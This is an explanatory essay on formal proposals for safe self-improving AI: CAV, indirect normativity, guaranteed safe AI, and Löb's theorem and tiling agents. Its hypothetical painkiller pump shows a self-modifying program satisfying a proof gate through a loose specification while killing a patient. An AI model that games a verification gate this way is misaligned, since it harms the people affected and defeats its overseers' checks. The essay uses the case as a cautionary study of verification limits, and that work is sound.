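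Hibbard proposed that the AI recognise human happiness and unhappiness, combine everybody's into one number, weight the long-term future heavily, and learn whatever behaviour raises that number. He dismissed the smiley-face scenario because he thought a superintelligence could surely tell a person from a drawing. But the scenario doesn't require the AI to confuse the two. If its reward comes from whatever a detector classifies as a smile, it can know that it is producing drawings and still have no reason to stop.

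Hibbard also argued that Gödel's incompleteness theorem was an obstacle to any proof that a goal would never change. The theorem shows that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. He added Roger Penrose's much-disputed argument that a machine based on such a system must be less capable than humans. Neither point by itself makes the project impossible. A given system cannot prove every truth about programs, but engineers can choose a program whose important properties it can prove, as Yudkowsky said of chips that multiply numbers.

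### Averaging people as they are

Goertzel disliked the idea of an AI that tells people what they really want. In the series of blog posts that includes *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent*, he altered an example from Yudkowsky's essay. In the original, Fred decides to murder Steve, but a wiser Fred would be horrified, so the AI doesn't count the murder as part of Fred's volition. In Goertzel's version, Fred decides to marry Susie, and the AI rules out the marriage because it finds that she reminds him of his mother and that a wiser Fred would be disgusted. Goertzel thought most people would be wary of such a machine. He argued that part of being Fred is finding out for himself that he doesn't love Susie in the right way.

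Goertzel's alternative to Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV), called Coherent Aggregated Volition (CAV), takes people's goals and beliefs roughly as they are. He called a person's combined goals and beliefs a "gobs". An AI would search for a single gobs that scores well on four measures: logical consistency, compactness, average similarity to everyone's actual gobs, and the evidence for its beliefs. Goertzel pointed out that programmers could try this on simple software agents straight away, whereas he had no clear idea how to do practical research on CEV.

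CAV is closer to a formula, but the programmers would still have to choose a logic, a measure of evidence, a measure of compactness and a way of trading the four scores against one another. They would also have to choose a kind of average, because Goertzel allowed averages based on different powers. Suppose that three people's views lie at distances 0, 0 and 3 from one candidate, and all at distance 1.2 from another. By the ordinary average, the first candidate is closer (1 against 1.2). If the AI squares the distances, averages them and takes the square root, the second is closer (1.2 against about 1.7), so the choice of exponent decides whether two people can overrule the third.

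Goertzel regarded this freedom as a strength because it lets different groups produce and debate different results. He suspected that CEV would leave as many details unspecified if anyone wrote it down precisely. He also had some experimental evidence against repairing views step by step. When he gave a probabilistic reasoning program an inconsistent set of beliefs and let it fix them one at a time, it sometimes ended up with beliefs very far from the originals, even when a consistent set was close to them. An AI that removes the contradictions from Fred's views could likewise end up with views very far from his.

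He conceded that CAV would probably inherit more of humanity's bad side than CEV would. If most of a population favoured cruelty to some minority, the average of its values would favour it too. In his October 2010 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he said that CAV was neither guaranteed to succeed nor neatly formalised. He had come to think that an AI would learn human values best by living among people, a process that is hard to express as a theorem.

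### Defining the goal as the result of a deliberation

Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist, came closer to a mathematical definition in a 2012 essay, *A Formalization of Indirect Normativity*. Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a way to find the right goal, as CEV does, rather than the goal itself. Christiano's definition begins with a detailed record of how one person's brain responds to its inputs, and uses the simplest programs that reproduce the record as a model of that person. It then places the model in an imaginary world with an enormously powerful computer and as much time as it needs. The model thinks, consults copies of itself, runs any calculations it wants, and finally writes down a utility function, which is the AI's goal.

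Nobody has to run this process for Christiano's utility function to be definite, just as the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π has a definite value although no one has calculated it. An AI could make reasonable guesses about the function long before it could compute it. From the start, it could rule out a function that rewards killing everyone, because a decent person with unlimited time to think would almost certainly not write one down.

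The formula here is nearly complete, but it may not refer to the right thing. The simplest program that matches a record of someone's brain might behave like that person only in situations similar to the recorded ones, and the imaginary world is nothing like them. Even a perfect copy might go mad there, or talk itself into something monstrous. Christiano himself did not consider the proposal an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

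An AI that is to shape the whole future needs answers to open questions in ethics, decision theory, the philosophy of mind and much else. In *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"* (2013), the cryptographer Wei Dai described three ways to supply them. The AI's builders could solve these problems first and program in the answers ("normative AI"). They could have the AI use human minds to do its philosophy, without anyone understanding how those minds do it ("black-box metaphilosophical AI"). Or they could work out what doing philosophy consists of and write it as an algorithm ("white-box metaphilosophical AI"). CEV and Christiano's definition are both largely black-box approaches.

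Dai thought all three looked superhumanly difficult. Philosophers have argued about ethics for over two thousand years without settling it, and they know even less about how philosophical progress works. The black-box approach avoids both problems, but its builders can't test it well because they have no independent way to tell whether the simulated philosophers' answer is right. A proof could show that the AI follows the procedure, but not that the procedure produces good results.

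Hibbard eventually moved away from proof altogether. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), which lists MIRI as one of his affiliations, he argued that people cannot adequately describe their values with any set of rules and that an AI should learn them statistically. Because it is difficult to prove that an AI has ethical properties, he proposed that designers estimate the probability of failure and minimize it.

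This fits learned values better than a theorem does, but the estimate needs a basis. Hibbard himself expected future AIs to learn models of the world too complex for any human to understand. In his example, a corporation's AI knows so much about billions of customers that the chief executive stops trying to follow it and says, "Maximize profits." An estimate of the risk from such a machine would depend on a model that nobody could check. Even a low estimate may not be enough, because if the machine rewrites itself a billion times, a one-in-a-million chance of failure per rewrite gives about a thousand expected failures.

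### Where a correct theorem can fail

A proof about an AI has the form "if these assumptions hold, the AI will do this". A well-known proof of this form concerns seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware). In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof that the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C code met its specification. They assumed, among other things, that the hardware worked and that the compiler correctly translated the code into machine instructions. If either assumption fails, the theorem remains true, but the computer may misbehave.

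A stray particle can flip a bit in a memory chip, and if that changes one of a program's instructions, the proof no longer applies to the program that is running. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky considered a "flight recorder" that would let people replay an AI's history and confirm that no radiation-induced bit flip had affected it. Replaying part of the history would take as much computing power as the AI had used the first time. He thought the recorder worth having for a very well-funded project, but expected it to reduce anxiety much more than risk.

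The physics may be wrong too. Goertzel noted that a scientist in the 1800s could have used the accepted laws of nature to prove nuclear weapons impossible. Such an error matters more for a superintelligence than for a pacemaker. New physics rarely changes how ordinary machines behave at ordinary energies, but a superintelligence might discover and use effects that its designers left out of their model.

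Proofs can contain mistakes, as Fox and Sotala warned, and a program that checks proofs may have a bug. But the most dangerous failure is one in which every line of the proof is correct.

Suppose a hospital pump gives a patient up to 10 mg of a painkiller every six hours, or at most 40 mg a day. The engineers' specification says only that no single dose may exceed 10 mg. The pump's software can modify itself, and a gate accepts any new version that comes with a proof that it meets the specification. The software generates a version that checks the patient's pain every ten minutes and gives either 10 mg or the amount that would relieve the pain, whichever is smaller. The smaller of the two is never more than 10 mg, so the proof is correct and the gate accepts the new version. The patient then dies of an overdose, because the pump can now give 144 doses a day, or 1,440 mg, which is 36 times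 the old maximum.

The engineers knew that doses were six hours apart, so they didn't think to write it down. They could add a limit of 40 mg in any 24 hours, but a pump that gives no painkiller would also meet that specification, and so would one that gives the whole 40 mg within half an hour. They could fix these cases too, but only if somebody thinks of each problem before the software finds it. Proving goal preservation would not help, since the new version preserved the stated goal.

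### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, takes up the old ambition in a more limited form, without trying to write down what humanity wants. In its framework, a *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a checkable certificate that the AI meets the specification according to the model. Where certainty is out of reach, the certificate may give a bound on the probability of harm.

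The world model is the main advance over the pump's first specification, which covered only the pump. It lets the engineers specify that the patient must never have more than 25 mg of the drug in the body. Suppose that in their model the body removes half of the drug every six hours. If the pump gives 10 mg every six hours, the amount in the body just after a dose approaches 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20 mg without exceeding it, so the verifier certifies the pump.

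Then a patient arrives with failing kidneys and takes 18 hours to clear half of the drug. About 79% of each dose remains when the next is given, and the amount in the body climbs towards 48 mg, nearly twice the limit. The certificate was correct, but it was based on a patient who clears the drug faster. The engineers can ask for a proof that covers every patient with a drug half-life of 18 hours or less, but the dose must then fall to about 5 mg, which gives a patient with healthy kidneys half as much pain relief as before. Modelling a wider range of conditions makes a guarantee more trustworthy but often makes the machine less useful.

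Andrew Dickson raised this kind of objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Proofs are about symbols, he argued, so a guarantee about the physical world is only as good as the model and measurements behind it. Engineers can model a pump well, but they have nothing close to the models of human biology or society they would need to guarantee that an AI won't help cause a pandemic or manipulate an election. He didn't expect better AI to remove this obstacle soon, because the detailed data about people and places would still be missing.

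Dalrymple and colleagues agreed that the guarantee holds only relative to the model. They replied that a model can include its own uncertainty, that engineers already get good results from imperfect models of aircraft and bridges, and that safety specifications can begin with narrow tasks. This is a good answer for an AI that runs a pump or balances an electricity grid, but a much weaker one for a general assistant that talks to millions of people, since almost any effect it has might depend on what somebody thinks. The framework avoids having to state human values, mainly by choosing tasks for which a short list of forbidden outcomes is enough.

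Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government body that funds speculative research, gave £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme based on this approach. Dalrymple was its first director. One of the programme's aims was to have advanced AI help write the models and proofs, which would otherwise take far too much human labour.

### When proofs become cheap

The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years. Nobody could put that much work into verifying every rewrite of a large program. AI has begun to change this by writing proofs in Lean, a language in which a small, trusted program checks every step. By July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had used Lean to solve three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. *Provably safe systems* emphasised that people can use proofs from an AI they don't trust, because the checker works the same way wherever a proof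 came from.

This makes a gate that requires proofs much more practical. A self-modifying program could submit a thousand candidate rewrites in a day with a proof for each, and the gate could check them all without a human mathematician. Faster proofs also make it easier to correct a specification, since the engineers no longer lose years of work whenever they discover a missing clause. They could also ask an AI to look for harmful programs that satisfy a draft specification, and it might find the ten-minute painkiller pump before the pump is used on a patient.

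But somebody still has to decide what to prove. People translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand before AlphaProof started on them, and a mistranslation could have produced a flawless solution to the wrong problem. A reader can check those translations against the exact statements in ordinary mathematical language, but "Do what is good for people" has no exact statement to check against. If the same AI writes both the specification and the proof, it can make the proof easy by choosing a specification that rules out very little, so a person must check the specification as skeptically as mathematicians used to check the proof.

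Invented figures can illustrate how much automated proof would reduce risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the hardware fails in a way that matters, a 2% chance that the world model is badly wrong, a 20% chance that the specification permits a disaster, and a 5% chance that a handwritten proof contains a serious error. The total risk is at most the sum, 28%. A perfect proof checker would lower that limit to 23%. Halving the risk from the specification would lower it to 18%, but a theorem prover cannot do that alone.

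A fast checker can examine the proof attached to today's rewrite, but it can't examine proofs that don't exist yet. An AI that builds a more capable successor must decide whether to trust the proofs that the successor will find later, about actions that neither of them has thought of.

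## Why an agent that acts on proofs cannot simply trust its successor

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper on tiling agents studies this decision in a deliberately simple setting, where agents reason in a formal system and act only on what they have proved. In the most straightforward version of the model, a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents a parent from trusting its successor's future proofs, even though such trust should be easiest in this setting.

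### An agent that acts only on proofs

Suppose a computer controls the gate of a dam, and its goal is to keep the town downstream from ever flooding. It reasons in a formal system, *T*, whose axioms describe arithmetic, the river and the gate. It may open the gate by some amount only after proving in *T* that this won't flood the town. If it finds no proof, it leaves the gate alone, which is harmless in this example.

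The computer now considers handing over to a faster successor that has the same goal, reasons in the same *T* and obeys the same rule. Building the successor is an action like any other, so the parent needs a proof that building it is safe. The parent can't get this proof by working out what the successor will do, because a faster successor is useful for finding gate settings that the parent would not have found in time. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore had the parent reason about the successor's actions only in general terms. MIRI calls this Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

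The parent can read the successor's code, and from the code it can prove this:

- Whenever the successor opens the gate by an amount *b*, *T* proves that *b* is safe.

To approve the successor, it needs this:

- Whenever the successor opens the gate by an amount *b*, *b* is safe.

The two statements differ, even though the parent treats a proof in *T* as a good enough reason for its own actions. The existence of a proof is a fact about strings of symbols, whereas the town's safety depends on a river. To infer that *b* is safe from the existence of a proof, the parent needs to know that if *T* proves *b* is safe, then *b* is safe. This is one instance of the soundness schema for *T*, which contains the statement "if *T* proves *A*, then *A*" for every sentence *A*.

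Anyone who believes the axioms of *T* would accept the schema, since valid steps from true axioms lead only to true conclusions. The parent acts on those axioms, but it can't derive the schema from them.

The parent could instead check each of the successor's proofs as it arrives. Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes a machine M that builds an assistant, M′, to prove theorems for it. M knows that M′ reasons correctly in the same system, so it knows in advance that each proof will pass, but it still can't act on a theorem M′ has proved until it has checked the whole proof line by line. At the dam, the fast successor would have to wait for the slow parent to read every proof while the river rose, so the parent would not really have handed over control.

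### Löb's theorem

The theorem applies to Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and to any formal system of the usual kind that contains it. Such a system can express facts about its own proofs, because logicians can code each proof as a number, and whether a number codes a valid proof is then a question of arithmetic. Write □*A* for the arithmetical statement that *T* proves *A*. Löb's theorem is then:

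If *T* proves □*A* → *A*, then *T* proves *A*.

*T* can prove an instance of the soundness schema only for a sentence that it can already prove. For example, the parent can conclude "if *T* proves that opening the gate by two metres is safe, then it is safe" only if *T* already proves that opening it by two metres is safe. The parent therefore cannot use the schema to establish anything that *T* could not prove without it.

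If *T* contained the soundness schema for itself, it would prove every sentence, including "opening the gate completely during a flood is safe", so the dam computer would have a proof in favour of anything it might do.

When *A* is the sentence 0 = 1, □*A* → *A* means that *T* never proves 0 = 1, and so that *T* is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if *T* proved this, it would also prove 0 = 1. So a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. More generally, Löb's theorem implies that *T* can't prove □*A* → *A* for any sentence *A* that it can't prove.

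The proof depends on a sentence that refers to its own provability. By a standard technique that goes back to Gödel, one can construct, for any *A*, a sentence *L* for which *T* proves

*L* ↔ (□*L* → *A*).

If *A* is "opening the gate completely is safe", then *L* amounts to "if this sentence is provable, opening the gate completely is safe". The proof also uses three facts about provability:

- If *T* proves *B*, then *T* proves □*B*, because checking a finished proof is a finite calculation.
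- *T* proves □(*B* → *C*) → (□*B* → □*C*), because joining a proof of *B* → *C* to a proof of *B* gives a proof of *C*.
- *T* proves □*B* → □□*B*, which is the fact about finished proofs, carried out inside *T*.

Now suppose that *T* proves □*A* → *A*. Then *T* proves each of these lines:

1. *L* → (□*L* → *A*), from the definition of *L*.
2. □(*L* → (□*L* → *A*)), because *T* has proved line 1.
3. □*L* → □(□*L* → *A*), by joining proofs.
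4. □*L* → (□□*L* → □*A*), by joining proofs again.
5. □*L* → □□*L*, by the last of the three facts.
6. □*L* → □*A*, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □*L* → *A*, from line 6 and the supposition that □*A* → *A*.
8. *L*, because line 7 is the very statement to which *L* is equivalent.
9. □*L*, because *T* has proved line 8.
10. *A*, from lines 7 and 9.

The argument doesn't use the supposition until line 7, and three lines later it establishes that *T* proves *A*. It doesn't depend on what *A* means, so it works equally well for a safe gate setting and a disastrous one.

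*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* (2017) describes a simple version of the successor problem. Somebody asks a program X either whether it would like some chocolate or whether, after seeing the source code of another program Y, it accepts Y as its successor. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate and so does every program it accepts, every program those programs accept, and so on. X can consult an imaginary device that correctly reports whether any given sentence is provable in Peano arithmetic (PA).

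A natural design has X say yes to chocolate and accept Y exactly when PA proves that Y is a winner. This X is a winner, since PA doesn't prove falsehoods, but it rejects an exact copy of itself. To see why, let D be a program that always refuses chocolate, so that PA easily proves D is a loser. If PA could prove that X is a winner, it could also prove that X never accepts D, and therefore that PA never proves "D is a winner". An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so PA would then have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. PA therefore can't prove that X is a winner, so X rejects its copy.

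LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls an agent's inability to prove that later agents can be trusted the "Löbian obstacle". Löb's theorem is also relevant to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine.

### A chain that gets weaker

Löb's theorem prevents a consistent system from proving its own soundness, but a stronger system can still prove a weaker one sound. So the parent could reason in a stronger system than its successor does. Let PA+1 be PA with the soundness schema for PA added as axioms, and let PA+2 be PA+1 with the soundness schema for PA+1 added.

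An agent that reasons in PA+2 can approve a successor that reasons in PA+1. The successor acts only after proving in PA+1 that the action is safe, and the parent's axioms state that such proofs are right. This also covers the successor's decision to build another agent, because it must prove that action safe too. The PA+1 agent can approve a PA agent in the same way. But the PA agent has no soundness schema for PA, so it can't approve another agent that reasons in PA. It could approve one that uses only a fragment of PA, but then each successor would still have to reason in a weaker theory than its parent.

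The agents also lose some ability at each handover, whereas a self-improving AI is supposed to gain it. For example, an engineer might attach to the dam a second computer that searches through all the proofs in PA and opens the gate if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. The PA+2 and PA+1 agents can prove that it will never find one, so they can let the engineer switch the computer on. The PA agent must refuse, because it would have to prove that PA is consistent, which it can't do. Nobody would build such a device, but it shows that a parent can recognise a safe action when its descendant can't.

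The countdown doesn't have to be short. An AI that expected to rewrite itself a billion times could start with PA+1,000,000,000. A system called PA+ω contains PA+*n* for every whole number *n*. An agent that uses it can give its successor any *n*, however large, but it must choose a particular one, and the countdown starts from there. Logicians can define stronger systems, labeled with larger infinite numbers, but these also lead to a finite chain because every descending sequence of such numbers ends.

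No agent in the chain can approve a successor equal to itself. This is more troubling than the limit on the chain's length, which a real machine might never reach. The problem also affects an agent that never builds anything, because an agent that keeps running is in effect its own successor. The dam computer can't prove in *T* that whatever it proves safe tomorrow will be safe, so it has no general proof that it should leave itself in charge overnight.

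### What a solution would have to provide

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set four requirements for a better way of reasoning. One is indefinite tiling, which means that each agent can approve a successor like itself, and that successor can approve another, without any loss of trust or mathematical strength. The chain from PA+2 to PA fails this requirement.

Another goal was "naturalistic trust", which means that an agent should believe a conclusion when it learns that something else in its environment reached it by the same reasoning the agent uses. M lacks this trust if it accepts the conclusions of M′ only after rereading all of its work. A purely logical agent has good reason to treat another machine's proofs like its own, since a proof is equally valid whichever machine found it.

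Reflective trust is the same attitude towards oneself. In Weaver's example, a machine proves in about a page that it could prove *A*, but the proof of *A* itself would be astronomically long. The machine can't act on *A* until it has written out that longer proof, which it may never have time to do.

Weaver noticed that a small change to the rule for acting would handle both kinds of trust. The rule could let a proof of □*A* permit whatever a proof of *A* permits. *Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) uses a similar idea, in which an agent proves that safety proofs will exist later instead of proving safety directly. But Weaver also found cases that the changed rule misses. A machine might be able to prove "either *A* or □*A*" but neither half alone. It must then do nothing, even though a proof of either half would permit the action.

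The machine cannot simply ignore the words "it is provable that" wherever they appear, because Weaver showed that this can turn truths into falsehoods. For example, PA proves that if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1. Removing the references to provability leaves the false statement that if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1.

The remaining requirement is that if an agent has proved that, for every number *n*, it can prove *A*(*n*), it should be able to conclude that *A*(*n*) holds for every *n*. For example, if the dam computer has proved that it can prove the gate safe on any given day, it should believe that the gate is safe every day. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this reflective coherence.

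Weaver proved that this requirement, taken literally, is impossible to meet. Let *S* be any consistent system that contains PA and has a mechanically checkable list of axioms, and let *A*(*g*) be "the number *g* does not code a proof in *S* that 0 = 1". The following argument can be carried out inside *S* for any *g*. If *g* doesn't code such a proof, a finite calculation confirms this, so *S* proves *A*(*g*). If *g* does code one, then *S* is inconsistent and proves everything, including *A*(*g*). *S* therefore proves the statement "for every *g*, *S* proves *A*(*g*)". If *S* were reflectively coherent, it would then also prove that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1. This would be a proof in *S* of its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

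Weaver still thought the agent could reasonably *act* as if the general statement were true. A workable version of the requirement must therefore either separate what an agent may act on from what it can prove, or accept something slightly weaker than full coherence.

Weaver raised this difficulty before the tiling paper did, in *Predicativity beyond Gamma_0* (2007). His target was a widely accepted account of predicativism, the philosophy that mathematicians should build sets up from below. Logicians claimed to have found the exact limit of what a predicativist can prove. Weaver objected that if outsiders can show that a rational person would accept every statement in some collection, then that person should be able to see this too, and go beyond the collection by asserting that it is consistent. Someone might reply that the person sees an acceptable proof for each statement but can't go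 on to accept them all. Weaver found it "difficult to imagine a plausible set of beliefs" that would have this effect. The proof-based agent is in this position, because it can prove that a proof exists for every *g* but can't go on to accept all the statements those proofs establish.

### Why people and ordinary programs are not stuck

People make plans that depend on their own future judgement, and software routinely updates itself, yet Löb's theorem doesn't seem to cause problems for either. In the discussion below *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a participant asked how an AI differs from a calculator in this respect. A graduate student in machine learning added that almost all learning is a kind of self-modification, so existing algorithms were already modifying themselves constantly.

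The theorem limits what a system can prove about its own proofs. Calculators, and learning algorithms that adjust their numbers by a fixed rule, don't try to prove anything about themselves. They avoid the obstacle because they don't check whether the next version will be reliable, so they also have no guarantee that it will be. Another participant in the discussion thought the important difference was whether an agent can look at its own future behaviour and conclude that it will change its beliefs sensibly as evidence arrives, rather than whether it modifies itself.

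People do reflect on themselves in this way without waiting for a proof. Mathematicians who work in PA generally believe that PA is consistent, although they can't prove it in PA. In effect they have moved to PA+1, partly because of long experience and a sense of what the axioms mean. Their example shows that an intelligent being can get past the obstacle, but not that the human method is reliable enough for an AI that rewrites itself a billion times, which was the point of Fallenstein's thought experiment about the emulated brain.

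The obstacle therefore applies to an agent that considers how reliable its successor will be and requires a proof of that reliability in its own system. A designer who drops this requirement avoids the theorem but needs another basis for confidence. Probabilistic reasoning is the obvious candidate, but in 2013 Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had only a very crude extension of their model to probabilistic agents.

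The graduate student expected AI researchers to solve most of MIRI's problems as a side effect of more fundamental work, because any sophisticated AI would need the answers. Another participant agreed that the results were probably either necessary for every AI or useful for none, but thought that finding important ideas well before anyone could build machines that used them would leave more time to understand the consequences.

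A more sceptical critic, Jonah, doubted that the model had anything to do with future AI. He could think of many other models of a self-improving system, such as the Chinese economy or a chess program that adjusts how it weighs positions, and guessed there might be ten billion no less plausible than the paper's. He expected the first general AI to consist of many interacting modules, like a human mind, and thought researchers would need many experiments before they could usefully narrow down the possibilities.

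Yudkowsky answered that ideas carry over from one design to another, so researchers don't have to guess the right design at the start. He said he would be interested in a paper showing how an economy could build another economy while keeping all its prices tied to one constant set of basic values, since that would be another way to study goal preservation. This is a strong defence of simple models in general, but Löb's theorem applies only to systems that satisfy its conditions, and a collection of interacting modules that never proves anything may not satisfy them.

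Yudkowsky did not predict that the Löbian obstacle would prevent anyone from building AI, and he described the paper's contents as "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". The paper's agents reason in first-order logic, an ordinary formal logic that suits the inside of a computer chip but fits most of the outside world badly. He chose it because logicians already had good tools for studying how such systems reason about themselves.

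He compared the work to describing a machine that plays perfect chess with unlimited computing power. Such a description is far from a working program like Deep Blue, but anyone who can't give it has misunderstood something basic about chess. He admitted that nobody could be certain the comparison held for self-modifying AI, and that it was "neither obvious nor certain" that work on Löb's theorem would bring a Friendly AI closer. The work was attractive because researchers could state the problem exactly and tell whether a proposed solution worked. He also thought readers needed the logical case to understand two harder problems later in the paper, about agents that reason with probabilities and agents with limited computing power. The paper did not even partly solve either problem.

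## Attempts to restore trust between an agent and its successor

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found "technical methods" for getting around the Löbian obstacle in agents that act on proofs, but acknowledged in the abstract of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* that they had only partly addressed the underlying puzzles. Later researchers tried replacing proof with probability.

All of these repairs are attempts at Vingean reflection, and the problem also arises for agents that don't build other agents. *Vingean reflection*, an online article by Yudkowsky, gives the example of a chess player who decides to think for another minute. She can't know what she will think, or she would have thought it already. But she must expect her thoughts to aim at winning, or the extra minute would be a mistake.

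MIRI's *New report* summarises a 2015 paper in which Fallenstein and Nate Soares treated this as a general problem. They argued that the usual model of a rational agent, which scores every action by its expected utility, leaves the problem out. To score the action "build this successor", such an agent would have to predict everything the successor will do. They didn't expect real AIs to act only on proofs, but they thought proof-based agents were the best available formal model of how to reason about a successor in general terms.

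Some simple repairs make things worse. Suppose the dam computer may take an action if it proves that the action is either safe or provably permitted, where "permitted" means that the action passes this same test. The second condition is meant to let the computer rely on proofs about proofs. But the computer can use the definition of the test to prove "if *T* proves that this action is permitted, then it is permitted". By Löb's theorem, *T* then proves that the action is permitted. The same argument permits every action, including opening the gate completely during a flood.

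Another idea is to add a word for "true" to the system, so that the agent can say that everything its successor proves is true. Weaver explained why this doesn't help. If the word applies to sentences that contain it, the system is inconsistent. If it applies only to sentences in the original language, the agent can say that everything the original system proves is true, but can't say the same of the enlarged system, which it now uses.

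### Theories that descend forever

The chain from PA+2 to PA ends because each theory proves the soundness schema for a weaker one. One could instead try an infinite chain, where *T*₀ is PA with the soundness schema for *T*₁, *T*₁ is PA with the soundness schema for *T*₂, and so on. Every theory has the same form, so no agent has to give its successor a visibly weaker one.

All of these theories are inconsistent, which can be proved using Löb's theorem. Let *A* be the statement that every theory in the sequence is inconsistent, and suppose that PA proves *A*. Each *T*ₙ contains PA, so it proves that *T*ₙ₊₁ is inconsistent. But the soundness schema in *T*ₙ implies that *T*ₙ₊₁ is consistent, so *T*ₙ is inconsistent. This holds for every *n*, so *A* follows. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if PA proves *A*, then *A*". By Löb's theorem PA proves *A*, and since PA proves only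 truths, *A* is true.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's repair attaches a condition to each soundness schema. ZF is Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a standard foundation for mathematics that is much stronger than PA. Let ψ(*n*) be "the number *n* does not code a proof in ZF that 0 = 1". The new *T*ₙ contains, for each sentence *B*, the axiom

ψ(*n*) → (if *T*ₙ₊₁ proves *B*, then *B*).

A computer can decode any particular *n* and check that it isn't a proof of 0 = 1. *T*ₙ can therefore prove ψ(*n*), and an agent that uses *T*ₙ can approve a successor that uses *T*ₙ₊₁. But if ψ(*n*) holds for *every* *n*, that means ZF is consistent, which PA can't prove. PA can therefore no longer prove that the whole chain of trust holds, so the proof of inconsistency fails.

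The repaired theories are consistent if ZF is. Suppose *T*₀ proved a contradiction. The first false line of the proof would have to be one of the new axioms, which could be false only if ψ(0) were true and *T*₁ also proved something false. The same reasoning applies to *T*₁, *T*₂, and so on, so ψ(*n*) would be true for every *n*, which means that ZF is consistent. This argument can be formalized in a theory only slightly stronger than PA. If *T*₀ did prove a contradiction, that theory could prove that it did, and could therefore prove that ZF is consistent. It is too weak to prove this, so *T*₀ proves no contradiction.

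The drawback is that every theory in the sequence proves that ZF is *in*consistent. Another argument from Löb's theorem shows why. Suppose PA proves that they all do. Then *T*ₙ proves that *T*ₙ₊₁ proves ZF inconsistent. If ψ(*n*) is true, *T*ₙ proves ψ(*n*), which lets it infer that ZF is inconsistent from the fact that *T*ₙ₊₁ proves it. If ψ(*n*) is false, then *n* codes a contradiction in ZF, and *T*ₙ proves that it does. Either way *T*ₙ proves ZF inconsistent, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that every theory in the sequence does. Yet for any number that somebody actually tries, *T*ₙ proves that the number doesn't code a contradiction.

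For some purposes, a false belief about set theory is harmless in a computer that runs a dam. If *T*₀ proved that the town would never flood and it then flooded, PA could verify the flood by calculating what the river does, and *T*₀ would contain a contradiction. Since *T*₀ is consistent, its conclusions that something will *never* happen are correct, provided its description of the river is, but its conclusions that something will *eventually* happen may be wrong.

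Suppose the dam's flood siren is broken. Each day a new computer takes over, using the next theory in the sequence, and it may put off the repair if it can prove that a later computer will do it. Today's computer reasons that tomorrow's will either repair the siren or put it off after proving that a later one will repair it. Today's computer trusts that proof, so it concludes that the siren will be repaired in either case and leaves it alone. Every later computer reasons the same way, so none of them ever repairs the siren. MIRI researchers call this the procrastination paradox.

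### An unspecified number of steps

Fallenstein's repair, parametric polymorphism, lets every generation use exactly the same theory. It adds a symbol *k* to PA, which stands for some whole number, but the axioms don't say which. The new axioms say:

If *k* > 0 and this theory proves a statement about *k*, then the statement is true with *k* − 1 in place of *k*.

The dam computer may now act only after proving that the action will keep the town dry for *k* days, counting today. Suppose that Monday's computer is considering whether to hand over to Tuesday's, which has the same theory and the same rule. It can reason as follows:

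1. Handing over won't flood the town on Monday.
2. Tuesday's computer will act only after proving that its action keeps the town dry for *k* days from Tuesday.
3. If *k* > 0, the new axioms turn that proof into a slightly weaker fact, which is that the town will stay dry for *k* − 1 days from Tuesday.
4. Monday and those *k* − 1 days make *k* days. If *k* = 0, there are no days to worry about.

The handover therefore passes the test. Tuesday's computer can approve Wednesday's by the same proof, and Wednesday's can approve Thursday's, without any successor needing a weaker theory.

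Someone outside the system can show that *k* could be any natural number. If *k* is 0, the new axioms are true because they apply only when *k* > 0. Now suppose that all the axioms are true when *k* is *n*. Then everything the theory proves is also true when *k* is *n*. That is all the new axioms require when *k* is *n* + 1, so the axioms are true for *n* + 1 as well. Since they are true for 0, they are true for 1, then for 2, and so on.

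The observer can now read Monday's proof with *k* = 3, as a guarantee that the town will stay dry from Monday to Wednesday. That proof relies on Tuesday's with *k* = 2, which covers Tuesday and Wednesday, and Tuesday's relies on Wednesday's with *k* = 1, which covers Wednesday alone. The numbers count down as they did from PA+3, but here the observer chose the 3, which appears nowhere in the computers. The observer could choose any other number, such as three million, and read the same proofs as a guarantee for that many days, and so concludes that the town will never flood.

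Monday's computer can't prove that *k* > 0. It can prove from its own axioms that if *k* > 0, then its theory is consistent, so a proof that *k* > 0 would give it a proof of its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. It can therefore prove that the town will stay dry for *k* days, but it can't rule out that *k* is 0.

Not knowing the value of *k* keeps the computers from putting off the repair when the siren breaks. Each computer may put it off only after proving that a later one will make the repair within *k* days. None can prove this, because *k* might be 0, so Monday's computer has to repair the siren itself.

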